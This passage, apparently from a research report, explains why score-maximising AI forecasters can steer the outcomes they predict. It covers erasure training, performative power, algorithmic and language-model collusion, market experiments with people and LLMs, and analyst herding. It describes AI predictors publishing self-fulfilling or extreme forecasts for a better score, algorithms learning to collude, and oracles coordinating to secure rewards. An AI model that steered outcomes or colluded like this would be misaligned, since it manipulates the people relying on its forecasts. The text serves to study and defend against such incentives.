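S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

Here q is the event's real probability, and G, the expected score for honesty, is a convex function, meaning that its graph curves upwards. If the forecast affects the event, q becomes f(p). Raising the forecast slightly then changes the expected score at the rate

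G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p).

The first term rewards accuracy, since it is positive when the forecast is too low and negative when it is too high. The second term rewards steering, and it grows with the strength of the public's response. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the forecaster gains by moving away unless the second term is zero too. The second term is zero there only if f is flat at that point or if the point is at the minimum of G, which is at 50% for the quadratic score.

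Such coincidences are rare. Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that f is smooth and drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't favour any exact value or slope. They prove that the best-scoring forecast, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, then has zero probability of being a fixed point. The theorem doesn't imply that the error is large. To find its size, set the rate above to zero, which for the quadratic score gives

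p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 0.5).

The error is the slope of the feedback times the forecast's distance from 50%, so it can't exceed half the slope. Suppose holders of the share reacted weakly, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p. The fixed point would be 37.5%, but the best-scoring forecast would be 33.3%. With that forecast, the share would fall 36.7% of the time. This forecaster understates the risk because, below 50%, a rarer event is easier to predict. If f is a straight line with a slope above 0.5, the best forecast is always 0% or 100%.

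The error also depends on the scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the error is at most about 22% of the slope.

### A repair for two outcomes

For a yes-or-no event, a designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a score for which G′ is tiny compared with G″. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), for example, the best forecast is off by at most the slope of f divided by K. In the share example, K = 50 keeps the error within one percentage point. But this score penalizes a small mistake near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%, so a model trained with it might learn very little about probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that keeps the error this small has this kind of defect.

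The repaired score also rewards the forecaster more at some fixed points than at others. In the bank-run example, where forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-confirming, the exponential score is highest at 0.9, so the forecaster would publish about 0.9 and a run would probably follow. A mirror-image score based on e^(−Kp) would lead it to publish about 0.1. The designer would therefore have to decide in advance which outcome is better.

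With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, because a forecast can vary in more than one direction and a score can't curve sharply enough in all of them at once. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for weak feedback, the smallest error a designer can guarantee is roughly proportional to the feedback's strength.

They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes to see how large the errors might be. In each case, a computer drew five probability distributions at random, one for each outcome, and mixed them in the proportions the forecaster published to get the real probabilities. The computer then searched for the forecast with the best expected quadratic score. Of 1,000 cases, 52 failed to finish within two minutes, leaving 948.

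The mean error was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities. A forecast that is seven percentage points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another has about this error. Half the cases had an error below 0.076, and a quarter were above 0.138. The error correlated less with the strength of the feedback (0.31) than with how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41). These random cases don't represent any real market, but they show that substantial errors don't require a specially constructed example.

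### Why an optimiser prefers extremes

If several forecasts would confirm themselves, a predictor that maximises its expected score never picks one that lies between two others. Because G curves upwards, the middle forecast always scores worse than at least one of its neighbours. In the bank-run example, 0.6 has an expected score of −0.24, while 0.1 and 0.9 both have −0.09.

A forecaster that maximises its quadratic score doesn't have to choose a fixed point, and this breaks the tie between 0.1 and 0.9 in favour of panic. The best forecast on the calm side is about 0.03, which scores −0.078. If the newspaper instead announces that a run is certain, one follows 94.6% of the time and the score rises to −0.054, so a forecaster maximising its score would make that announcement.

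*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital where the best-scoring forecast causes the most deaths. The intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of one type die 90% of the time without this care and 20% of the time with it. If the forecast is exactly 70%, they don't get the care and most die, roughly as predicted, so the forecast scores −0.13. If the forecast is 90%, they get the care and most survive, so the forecast scores −0.65. If patients get no extra care when there is no forecast, an erasure-trained predictor would publish 90%, a useful warning like the one about the student at the school.

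### Which training methods reward steering

In ordinary gradient training, a predictor publishes a forecast, then adjusts its parameters to bring the forecast closer to the outcome. The calculation treats the outcome as a fixed number, so it omits the steering term. For a share forecaster at 0.6, the average update is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that, like repeated refitting, this training leads to fixed points under suitable conditions, and that the predictor doesn't choose among them to serve any goal.

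Training can reward steering if it compares the scores of different published forecasts, because each score includes the effect of publishing that forecast. In the share example, a reinforcement learner that estimated a value for every possible forecast would settle on 1.0. A predictor that searched candidate forecasts for the one with the highest expected score would do the same. Hudson lists this kind of search as one route to steering.

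Selection between models can have the same effect. Suppose a firm trains many models by ordinary gradient methods, publishes forecasts from each and keeps the models with the best records. It will tend to keep models that happen to exaggerate, even though no single update rewarded exaggeration. This pressure is weak for one share, because a forecast of 0.7 beats 0.6 by only 0.01 in expected score. The firm would need about 1,800 days of each forecast for that difference to reach two standard errors. A firm that forecasts thousands of shares could gather enough cases much sooner.

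Hudson also mentions economic competition as a source of selection, which could undo the benefits of erasure. In the share example, a lone erasure-trained forecaster's published forecasts have an expected score of −0.27, compared with −0.20 for a forecaster that steers. Customers who judge forecasters by their published records would prefer the one that steers. A firm that uses erasure should therefore also choose between its models by their scores on erased days, but it can't make its customers do the same.

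A predictor might also start steering when it moves from historical data to live use. If past outcomes never depended on its forecasts, maximising the expected score and reporting the estimated probabilities would have produced the same answers throughout training. Their answers can differ only once people read the forecasts. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect honest reporting, because maximising the score takes an extra calculation that brings no benefit in training. But simplicity is only one influence on what a network learns, so this is weaker protection than a training method that never rewards steering.

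### How rivals weaken the incentive

Hardt and colleagues call a firm's ability to steer outcomes "performative power". They measure it as the largest average shift in people's data that the firm could cause by changing its predictor. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic app, for which it is how much the app could alter traffic by changing its published predictions. An investigator can estimate performative power by experiment without knowing the firm's goals or how its market works. An auditor who compares days when the forecast was withheld with days when it was published gets a lower bound on the firm's power, because withholding a forecast is one of the changes the firm could make.

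Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's possible gain from steering is at most proportional to its power. In the share example, a lone forecaster publishing 0.6 could lower the chance of a fall by 30 percentage points by publishing 0 instead, while one of five equal firms could lower it by only six.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified prediction market. Each trader submits one forecast and receives a score for it. The market's forecast is an average weighted by the traders' capital, and the outcome responds to that average. For a trader with weight w, the best forecast p under the quadratic score satisfies

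p − q = w f′(m)(p − 0.5),

where m is the market's forecast and q = f(m) is the real probability. This is the lone forecaster's formula with the slope multiplied by w, so a trader with 1% of the capital has 1% of the incentive to steer.

The table applies this formula to equal firms that forecast the share and compares them with equal firms that use erasure. It assumes that erasures are rare and that a silent firm has no influence that day.

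| Equal firms | Forecast if all maximise their published scores | Chance of a fall | Forecast if all use erasure | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 80% | 0.30 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 65% | 0.40 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 61% | 0.50 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 61% | 0.55 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.59 | 60% |

As the number of firms grows, both kinds of forecast approach the fixed point of 0.6. Erasure lowers the chance of a fall by 35 percentage points with one firm, 15 with two, and about three with ten. Competition therefore removes most of the reward for steering, but also most of erasure's protection against unintended self-confirmation.

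The results are different when one firm dominates. Suppose one firm has 90% of the influence and many tiny firms split the rest. If the leader maximises its published score, it publishes 1.0, the share falls 79% of the time, and the tiny firms correctly publish 0.79. The market's average forecast is then about 0.98, far less accurate than the tiny firms' forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues note this possibility, but point out that if everyone started following the tiny firms instead, the model would no longer describe the market.

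If the leader uses erasure, the share falls only 47% of the time. Erasure by the tiny firms makes almost no difference, because none of them can noticeably affect its own training data. Erasure also stabilised retraining most when one firm dominated. A regulator that could impose erasure on only one forecaster should therefore choose the most influential one.

The prediction-market result assumes that every trader knows f and forecasts once. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open what happens when traders forecast repeatedly and so can respond to one another's behaviour.

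### When separate predictors act as one

Competition weakens steering only if the firms don't collude. Hardt and colleagues point out that if firms collude, for example because the same investors own them, their combined power equals that of a monopoly. Five colluding share forecasters would all publish 1.0, and each would score −0.20, compared with about −0.24 if they competed. But each could do better by breaking the agreement. If the other four publish 1.0, the fifth gets its best score, −0.17, by publishing 0.81. A common owner could forbid this, while independent firms would need some other way to maintain the arrangement.

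Trading algorithms can learn to collude by themselves. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which two algorithms know the true value of an asset and decide how much to trade. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total. Heavy trading by the informed algorithms moves the price towards the true value and reduces their profits. Their combined profit is highest if both trade less, but either could earn more in a single period by trading more.

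The algorithms use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each action in each situation. The actions are 15 order sizes, and a situation consists of the previous price, the previous true value and the current true value. The algorithms begin by choosing at random and gradually shift to the orders with the highest estimates. They don't communicate. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate sessions, and a session counted as settled once both strategies had stayed the same for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

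In a wide range of markets, the algorithms earned more than they would have under competition. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the last price showed whether someone had traded aggressively. The algorithms learned to hold back after moderate price movements and to trade aggressively after large ones, which punished any algorithm that had not held back.

When random trading dominated, prices no longer revealed this information, but a learning bias had a similar effect. An algorithm that traded aggressively sometimes lost heavily because random orders moved the price against it. It then avoided aggressive trades, so it rarely discovered that the loss had been bad luck. Lucky gains didn't mislead it for long, because it repeated the successful order until its estimate came down. Both algorithms therefore became too cautious, which raised their joint profits.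 Under either mechanism, stronger collusion made prices less informative, and adding more informed traders weakened the collusion.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. They also acknowledge that the learning bias wouldn't count as collusion under a stricter definition used in earlier work. But the loss of information matters to anyone who relies on the price, whatever the behaviour is called.

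These findings apply only partly to forecasters. Punishment works because Q-learning takes future profits into account, whereas ordinary gradient training scores each forecast separately. The learning bias can arise even when the learner ignores future profits, but only if it rarely sees the results of some actions. A forecaster with a record of outcomes can calculate how any other forecast would have scored against them, so it won't misjudge forecasts just because it rarely makes them. The risk is greater if firms whose AI forecasters also trade, such as the start-ups that bet on prediction markets, train those systems on trading profits.

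The long training times are only partly reassuring. At one trade per day, 20 million periods would take about 80,000 years, but Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train algorithms in simulated markets before using them in real ones. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reports that newer learning methods also reach above-competitive prices with much less training than Q-learning. Language models can collude too. The 2026 survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes simulated auctions in which AI sellers colluded more when they could communicate, and some models were more prone to collusion than others.

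Predictors might also act together without communicating or learning to punish one another, if each treats its own choice as linked to the choices of similar predictors. Erasure doesn't prevent this. Ten erasure-trained firms would normally settle at a forecast of 0.55 for the share, but if each expected the other nine to match its choice, each would maximize its expected score on erased days by forecasting 0.75. In theory, two oracles that reason this way could use their answers to bring about a future in which both receive high rewards. Sceptics reply that such a plan would have to succeed before the questions were resolved, and that it depends on how the oracles make decisions.

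Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce predictors that consider only the effects they themselves cause, because the outcomes in the training data are the same whatever the predictor forecasts. But they warn that a capable predictor that also considered choices linked to its own would behave identically on those data, so its training record wouldn't show which kind of predictor it was.

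## Laboratory markets whose prices depend on forecasts

Most of the forecasters in the calculations so far have followed simple rules, such as refitting to last month's outcomes. Economists have used learning-to-forecast experiments to study what people do in the same position. In each period, participants forecast the price of an asset, and a computer calculates the price from the average of their forecasts. Participants can see past prices and their own past forecasts, but not anyone else's. They know whether higher forecasts raise or lower the price, but they don't know the formula.

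The experimenters pay participants only for accuracy. Typically, a perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and the payment falls with the square of the error until it reaches zero for an error of 7. They don't trade, so they can't profit from a rising price.

This leaves them little reason to steer. In the share example, a forecaster gained by publishing 1.0 because doing so made the outcome more predictable. In these markets, any random noise is equally large at every price, so no price is easier to forecast than another. In a typical market with six forecasters, raising one forecast by 10 raises the price by about 1.6, but allowing for that influence hardly changes the best forecast. If the other five all forecast 70, the sixth does best with 69.4, and the price is then 69.4 plus noise. So if prices stay far from the asset's underlying value, self-confirmation is a more likely cause than steering.

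### Two markets that differ only in sign

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, divided 78 participants into 13 markets of six, each lasting 50 periods. In seven markets, participants advised traders, who bought more of an asset when they expected a higher price:

price = (20/21)(average forecast + 3) + noise.

In the other six, they advised producers of a good that can't be stored. Producers who expect a high price make more of the good, and the extra supply lowers its price:

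price = (20/21)(123 − average forecast) + noise.

In both cases 60 is the fundamental price, the price that the market's underlying conditions justify, and the only fixed point. The slopes are equal in size and opposite in sign, so any systematic difference between the two groups of markets should come from the sign of the feedback.

Under negative feedback, prices swung widely at first but in most markets settled near 60 well before the tenth period. Under positive feedback, participants' forecasts usually agreed after a single period, but on the wrong price. In most of these markets the price oscillated slowly around 60, and in two it seemed to stay above 60. One participant's badly wrong forecast could enlarge the oscillations for some time, whereas similar mistakes had little effect under negative feedback.

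The payments help explain the difference. If everyone forecasts 70, the price under positive feedback is about 69.5 and each person earns 99% of the maximum. Under negative feedback, the price is about 50.5 and nobody earns anything. Under positive feedback, the group's error is only a twenty-first of the distance between its forecast and 60, so even a group that settled on 100 would earn about 93% of the maximum. Participants in most of these markets earned close to the maximum while the price was wrong.

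Heemeijer and colleagues also measured how much of the forecasting error participants shared. They split each group's squared error into the spread of forecasts around the group's average and the gap between that average and the price. The gap accounted for more than 60% of the error on average in both kinds of market, compared with about 17% if six people made unrelated errors. Part of the excess was unavoidable, because noise in the price affects everyone's error equally. That noise could explain much of the excess in the negative-feedback markets, where little other error remained. In the positive-feedback markets, the slow oscillations show that participants also shared a mistaken view of where the price was going. They couldn't copy one another's forecasts, so they must have formed that view from the price history they all saw.

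### The 2008 bubbles

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, used a market in which prices could go much further astray. Participants forecast the next period's price before they knew the current one, and their forecasts determined the current price:

current price = (average forecast of next price + 3)/1.05.

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects the 5% interest that investors could earn in a bank. Participants knew both numbers and could have worked out the fundamental price, 3/0.05 = 60. The computer rejected forecasts above 1,000, but participants learned of this limit only if they tried to exceed it.

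In five of the six markets, the price formed a large bubble, reaching up to fifteen times its fundamental value. It crashed once forecasts hit the limit, and then often rose again. The feedback slope was 1/1.05, or about 0.95, low enough for repeated retraining to converge. If everyone had forecast the last price they had seen, the price would have moved steadily towards 60.

But people extrapolated trends. Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2019), in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments*, describe this behaviour with the rule

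forecast = last price + γ(last price − price before that).

With this market's formula, prices converge if γ is below 1.05 and diverge if it is above. Suppose the last two prices were 70 and 80 and everyone uses γ = 1.3. They forecast 93, which makes the current price 91.4. They then forecast 106.3, which raises the price to 104.1, and each increase is larger than the one before. The slope alone therefore doesn't guarantee stability, because forecasters can respond to a price change by more than the change itself.

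These bubbles aren't manipulative equilibria, because the forecasts are wrong. The forecast of 93 was 11 below the actual price of 104.1 and would have earned nothing. All forecasts are correct only if the price's distance from 60 grows by exactly 5% per period, and four of the five human bubbles grew significantly faster. An auditor would easily notice such large errors. The 2004 markets come closer to the case that worries oracle designers, in which forecasts are nearly accurate but the price is still wrong.

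The timing in the 2008 market also resembles erasure in one respect. A forecast of the next price affects only the current price directly, so it isn't part of the formula for the price that will determine its score. Large bubbles formed anyway, because everyone reacted to the current price when making their next forecasts. (The parallel is loose, since each participant's next forecast still had a sixth of the weight in setting the next price.)

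### More forecasters

Bao and colleagues repeated the 2008 design in seven markets of 21 to 32 people, and large bubbles formed in six of the markets. Economists had reason to expect larger groups to be calmer, because each person has less influence and individual errors might cancel out. Bubbles in the typical large groups peaked after 13 to 16 periods, compared with 22 to 38 in the groups of six. In the one calm market, the price never went above 100. The instructions had mentioned 100 as a likely upper limit for the first two periods, and some participants may have treated it as a limit throughout.

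In *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments*, Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans (2019) connected laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to create six markets of 92 to 104 people, and compared them with 13 markets of six people. The fundamental price was 66. The table combines these results with those of the earlier experiments.

| Experiment | People per market | Very large bubbles | Smaller bubbles | No bubble |
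|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hommes and colleagues, 2008 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Bao and colleagues | 21–32 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Hommes and colleagues, 2019 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Hommes and colleagues, 2019 | 92–104 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In the 2019 experiment, group size made no clear difference. The average price was 139 in the large groups and 153 in the small ones, but with so few markets that gap could easily be chance. One person in a group of a hundred can move the price by only about a cent for each unit they change their forecast, but the group's combined influence is the same as in a small group. The individual errors also didn't cancel out. In the six bubble markets that Bao and colleagues studied, 56% to 69% of the squared error came from the gap between the average forecast and the price.

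The 2019 markets were calmer overall than the earlier ones, perhaps because of a new warning message. Whenever the price exceeded three times the asset's fundamental value, each participant had a 25% chance of seeing "Experts say the stock market is overvalued." When the message first appeared during a first bubble, those who saw it raised their forecasts by 13 on average, and those who didn't by 50, although the evidence for a difference is fairly weak (p = 0.075). In six of the eight small markets that reached this price level, the price started falling before it hit the limit of 1,000, but this happened in only one of the three large ones. The message can't directly explain why eight markets never reached that level.

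A few participants tried to steer the price. A bubble makes future prices hard to forecast, so someone who is earning nothing has a reason to end it. In one of Bao and colleagues' markets, with 24 people, a participant forecast 0 in period 31 and later explained that they were trying to bring the price down. Earlier in the same market, a small bubble had ended when two people forecast 0 or 1 for two or three periods. Paying participants for accuracy removes the reward for steering within a single period, but someone who plans ahead still has a reason to do it.

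Prices are even less stable when participants trade. *Bubble formation and (in)efficient markets in learning-to-forecast and optimise experiments* (Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz, 2017) compared groups that only forecast prices, groups that only chose how much to buy or sell, and groups that did both. Mispricing was smallest in the groups that only forecast. In some groups that did both, the price peaked at more than three times its fundamental value. Experiments with forecasting alone may therefore understate how unstable prices become when firms' AI systems also trade.

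### Looking further ahead

Bubbles are less common when participants forecast further into the future. Evans, Hommes and colleagues, in *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, assigned 240 people to markets of ten. The asset was a chicken that laid eggs and had a 5% chance of dying from avian flu each period. Some participants forecast the next period's price, and others forecast the average price over the next ten periods. A computer used each person's forecast to calculate how many chickens that person would trade.

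A longer forecast horizon weakens the feedback from forecasts to prices, because the current price matters less to someone planning over ten periods. In the experiment's underlying model, raising every forecast by one unit raises the price by 0.95 when everyone looks one period ahead, 0.86 when 30% look ten periods ahead, and 0.75 when everyone looks ten periods ahead. Markets with only short-horizon forecasters often strayed from the fundamental price for long periods. A share of 30% long-horizon forecasters was enough to bring prices back towards it.

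The change in slope from 0.95 to 0.86 seems small for such a large effect. Evans and colleagues attribute part of the effect to disagreement, since long-horizon forecasts varied more between people and were therefore less likely to reinforce a single trend. *Asset price volatility and investment horizons*, by Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra, also reports bubbles at short horizons but not at longer ones, where forecasts varied more and participants extrapolated less. These experiments change the strength of the feedback and the amount of disagreement together, so they can't show how much each contributes. The distinction matters for AI forecasters because models that agreed closely even about the distant future would lose the benefit of disagreement.

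### Language models as participants

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) gave the participants' instructions to language models and ran markets using the pricing rules from the 2004 experiment. Each market had six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Under negative feedback, GPT-4 markets settled in 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 markets in about 25, compared with about 10 for people. Under positive feedback, GPT-4 markets quickly settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 markets had large, slow swings. Like people, both models followed trends only when feedback was positive, but their strategies varied less than people's.

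These results depended on how much of its own earlier reasoning each copy received. GPT-4 markets settled when the copies received their last three or five responses, but not when they received only one. Chance also played a part. One GPT-3.5 bubble stopped growing when a copy lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it wrote that it expected the price to rise.

Several early studies suggested that language models would make markets calmer. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) report that *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) and one other study found older models less prone to bubbles than people, and that a third found that newer reasoning models forecast the fundamental value. They then tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 in the 2008 market, using six copies of the same model in each run, and counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300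 for at least three periods.

| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 6 | 430 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 17 | 425 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 20 | 255 |
| People (2008) | 6 | 5 | 204 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 6 | 187 |
| o3 | 6 | 6 | 145 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0 | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0 | 60 |

Five of the 15 models formed bubbles. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at or very near 60. The other seven, including GPT-4o Mini, formed no bubbles, but most of their copies made systematically biased forecasts. The earlier studies' findings therefore hold for many models, but markets of language models aren't reliably more stable than markets of people.

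The models that formed bubbles tended to be of middling ability. Weaker models didn't extrapolate strongly enough, and the strongest usually calculated the fundamental price and forecast that. Saxena and colleagues tested this idea by switching off the reasoning that Qwen3-14B normally does before it answers. All 20 runs with reasoning on formed bubbles, and none of the 40 with it off did. When they kept reasoning off but told the model to look for curved or accelerating trends, about half of 40 runs formed bubbles. In *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024) found a similar pattern in people, who used simpler forecasting rules and kept prices closer to the fundamental value when under high time pressure.

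Some models may have recognised the experiment, since o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could identify the original study when Saxena and colleagues showed them the instructions. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the pricing formula, which it hadn't been given. But recognition doesn't account for all the results, because none of the models knew that the human bubbles had peaked near 1,000, and o3 formed bubbles in every run despite recognising the study. Recognition could still have helped Gemini-3-Flash to stay at 60, and it wouldn't have that help in a real market.

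### Mixed markets

A market of different models is closer to the case of rival firms than a market of six copies of one model, because the copies aren't independently trained. Saxena and colleagues ran a market of six different models 50 times. In markets made up of copies of one model, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think always formed bubbles, while R1-Llama, Gemma, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini never did. The mixed market formed bubbles in 26 runs. In 15 others, the price barely moved and was usually close to 60. In six of the runs with bubbles, the price was fairly calm for the first 25 periods and became volatile only in the second half, so a test that stopped at period 25 would have missed those bubbles.

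The calm models helped produce these bubbles by raising their forecasts. The price rose well above 650, which is roughly the highest it could have reached if Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60 and the other four models had forecast the maximum of 1,000.

To study this change, Saxena and colleagues put either Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, earned little as the price rose, and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, at first blending the trend with the fundamental price. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to predict what the other participants would forecast and based its own forecast on that. It earned an average of 536 points per period, and GPT-5 Mini earned 320. With Gemini-3-Flash in the market, bubbles took 6.1 periods to form and 5.9 to fall by half. With GPT-5 Mini, both stages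 took about 9.2 periods. With six copies of Qwen3-14B, bubbles took 6.6 periods to form and 8.6 to fall by half.

Gemini-3-Flash made the bubbles sharper, but its explanations were about predicting the other forecasts, so this isn't good evidence of steering. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy has to abandon the fundamental price once its rivals move the market away from that price. Erasure-trained firms face the same pressure from their rivals. A developer who tested Gemini-3-Flash only with copies of itself would see its forecasts stay at 60 and would learn little about how it behaves among trend-followers.

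The mix of models in a market also affects whether bubbles form. Markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B and one other model formed bubbles in every run, while the market of six different models was unpredictable. Saxena and colleagues tested only one combination of six different models, so their 52% bubble rate isn't an estimate for AI markets in general.

### An experiment with erasure

None of these experiments withheld forecasts at random and rewarded participants only when their forecasts were withheld. Their pricing rules also don't suit such a test, because the price depends entirely on forecasts and there is no natural price when nobody makes one. When a participant in the 2019 experiment missed the deadline, the computer averaged the remaining forecasts. If it treated withheld forecasts the same way, withholding them would achieve almost nothing.

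A better test could use the profit rule from Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, with every amount multiplied by ten. The company would earn 60 with no forecasts, and 42 plus 0.6 times the average forecast when everyone publishes, so the fixed point would be 105. The computer would withhold each forecaster's forecast independently with a probability of 20%, much as the 2019 experiment chose who saw the message about overvaluation. Forecasters would learn from, and be paid for, only the periods in which their own forecast was withheld. The formulas for erasure with several firms give these predictions.

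| Condition | Forecast that participants should learn |
|---|---|
| One forecaster with erasure | 60 |
| Six with erasure, withheld forecasts have no influence | 80 |
| Six with erasure, the computer averages the remaining forecasts | 105 |
| Six without erasure | 105 |

If six forecasters in the second condition learned to forecast values close to 60, erasure would be more robust than the theory suggests. If they learned to forecast values well above 80, something other than the remaining influence would be raising their forecasts.

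Trend-following is one candidate. In a real market, a firm can train on erased days alone and still use yesterday's price as an input. That price helps predict what rivals will publish today, so a forecaster trained this way among trend-followers has reason to learn to follow trends too. The experiment should therefore show some groups the full price history and others only the prices from erased periods. A feedback slope of 0.6 would probably be too weak to produce bubbles, so the experimenters should also try a slope near 0.95, as in the 2008 market.

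Language models would suit this experiment better than people. The 2019 markets took about an hour to run 50 periods, and with 20% erasure only about ten of those would count towards a participant's score. Language models could also be retrained, which was missing from earlier experiments. The models that Saxena and colleagues tested adapted to the prices in their instructions, but their parameters never changed. In the new experiment, each model could start from a different base and, after every block of periods, train on its own erased records. A final block with all forecasts withheld would confirm that the profit returns to 60.

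## Herding among professional financial forecasters

Participants in the laboratory markets couldn't see one another's forecasts, and the experimenters paid them only for accuracy. Stock analysts at brokerages, by contrast, can look up what their rivals have published about the same company, as well as the average of the current forecasts, called the consensus. Their careers also depend on how employers and clients judge them. These conditions might lead analysts to herd, which means moving their forecasts closer together than their shared information warrants. They might also lead analysts to exaggerate their differences, which economists call anti-herding.

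### The cost of being wrong alone

The best-known theory of herding comes from David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, who in 1990 modelled two people making investment decisions one after the other. Both people care only about seeming well informed, and well-informed people tend to receive the same signals (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, 2011).

An invented example shows why the second of two analysts copies the first. Suppose half of all analysts are good and half are poor, and nobody, including the analysts, knows which are which. A share is equally likely to rise or fall. All the good analysts reach the same view, which is right 80% of the time, while a poor analyst's view is no better than a coin toss. Two analysts publish in turn, and readers assume that each reports their own view. Once the outcome is known, readers judge the second analyst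 as follows.

| Outcome | Chance that the second analyst is good |
|---|---|
| Both right | 65% |
| Only the second right | 53% |
| Both wrong | 46% |
| Only the second wrong | 13% |

If the second analyst privately disagrees with the first, the two views cancel out, and each is equally likely to be right. Readers will on average put the chance that the second analyst is good at 33% if this analyst dissents and 56% if the analyst copies. Copying is safer mainly because good analysts agree, so an analyst who is wrong alone is probably a poor one. When the second analyst copies for this reason, the analyst's own view never reaches the market.

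*Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2007) describes Brett Trueman's 1994 model, in which weaker analysts imitate stronger ones by publishing earnings forecasts close to those already announced, because clients pay more for analysts who seem able. Suppose a strong analyst has forecast earnings of $2.30 a share. A weaker analyst, having taken that forecast into account, expects $2.15 but publishes $2.25 to look like someone who found the same thing.

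Brokerages seem to punish some analysts for standing out. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, after controlling for accuracy, over bold forecasts that departed from the consensus. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik) found that accuracy helped analysts move to high-status brokerages, but so did being more optimistic than the consensus. When analysts covered shares their own employer had underwritten, these moves depended more on optimism and less on accuracy.

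### When standing out pays

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that concern for reputation can distort a forecast even when the forecaster has no rival to copy. Suppose everyone expects economic growth of 2%, but one forecaster's private research points to 4%. The research is as reliable as the common expectation, so the honest forecast is the midpoint, 3%.

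Readers who believe that the forecaster is honest can infer from a forecast of 3% that the research pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth to be 3%, so research that pointed to 4% will probably look inaccurate. The forecaster would rather have readers think the research pointed to 3%, and publishing 2.5% gives them that impression. In general, let τ be the precision of the private research (one divided by its variance) and ν the precision of the common expectation. An honest forecaster gives the research a weight of τ/(τ + ν), and one who shades the forecast in this way gives it the square of that weight.

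Rational readers would recognize the shading, so no precise forecast would be believable. In the simplest equilibrium, the forecaster reveals only whether the research suggested a figure above or below 2%. Readers take "above" to mean about 2.6% and "below" to mean about 1.4%.

A contest pushes forecasts the other way. Suppose many forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever comes closest, and joint winners share it. Honest forecasts cluster around 2%, so a forecaster who is right about an unusual year shares the prize with fewer people. Moving slightly away from the crowd costs little in the chance of winning and noticeably raises the value of a win. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that in equilibrium each forecaster gives private research a weight of

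C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/(2ν).

This is always more than the honest weight. In the growth example it is 0.62 instead of 0.5, and the forecaster publishes 3.24%.

Exaggeration makes each forecast less accurate but can make the average more accurate. If growth turns out to be 4% and the forecasters' research was right on average, honest forecasts average 3% and contest forecasts average 3.24%. Honest forecasters each shift their forecast towards the common expectation to allow for errors in their own research, but those errors would have cancelled out in the average anyway.

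Real forecasters probably face both reputational and competitive incentives. Marinovic and colleagues combine them in one model, where θ measures the strength of reputational concerns relative to competition. In the growth example, the forecast is 3.24% if θ is 0, 3% if it is 0.25 and 2.73% if it is 0.5. Forecasters are honest only if the two incentives balance exactly.

### Telling herding from shared information

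Forecasts can cluster without herding, because analysts read the same company reports. Suppose the forecasters' private research on growth were only a tenth as precise as the common expectation. Honest forecasts would then typically lie within 0.3 points of their average and miss the outcome by about one point. Marinovic and colleagues note that a 2004 paper treated this combination of close agreement and large errors as a strong sign of herding, but that honest, poorly informed forecasters produce it too.

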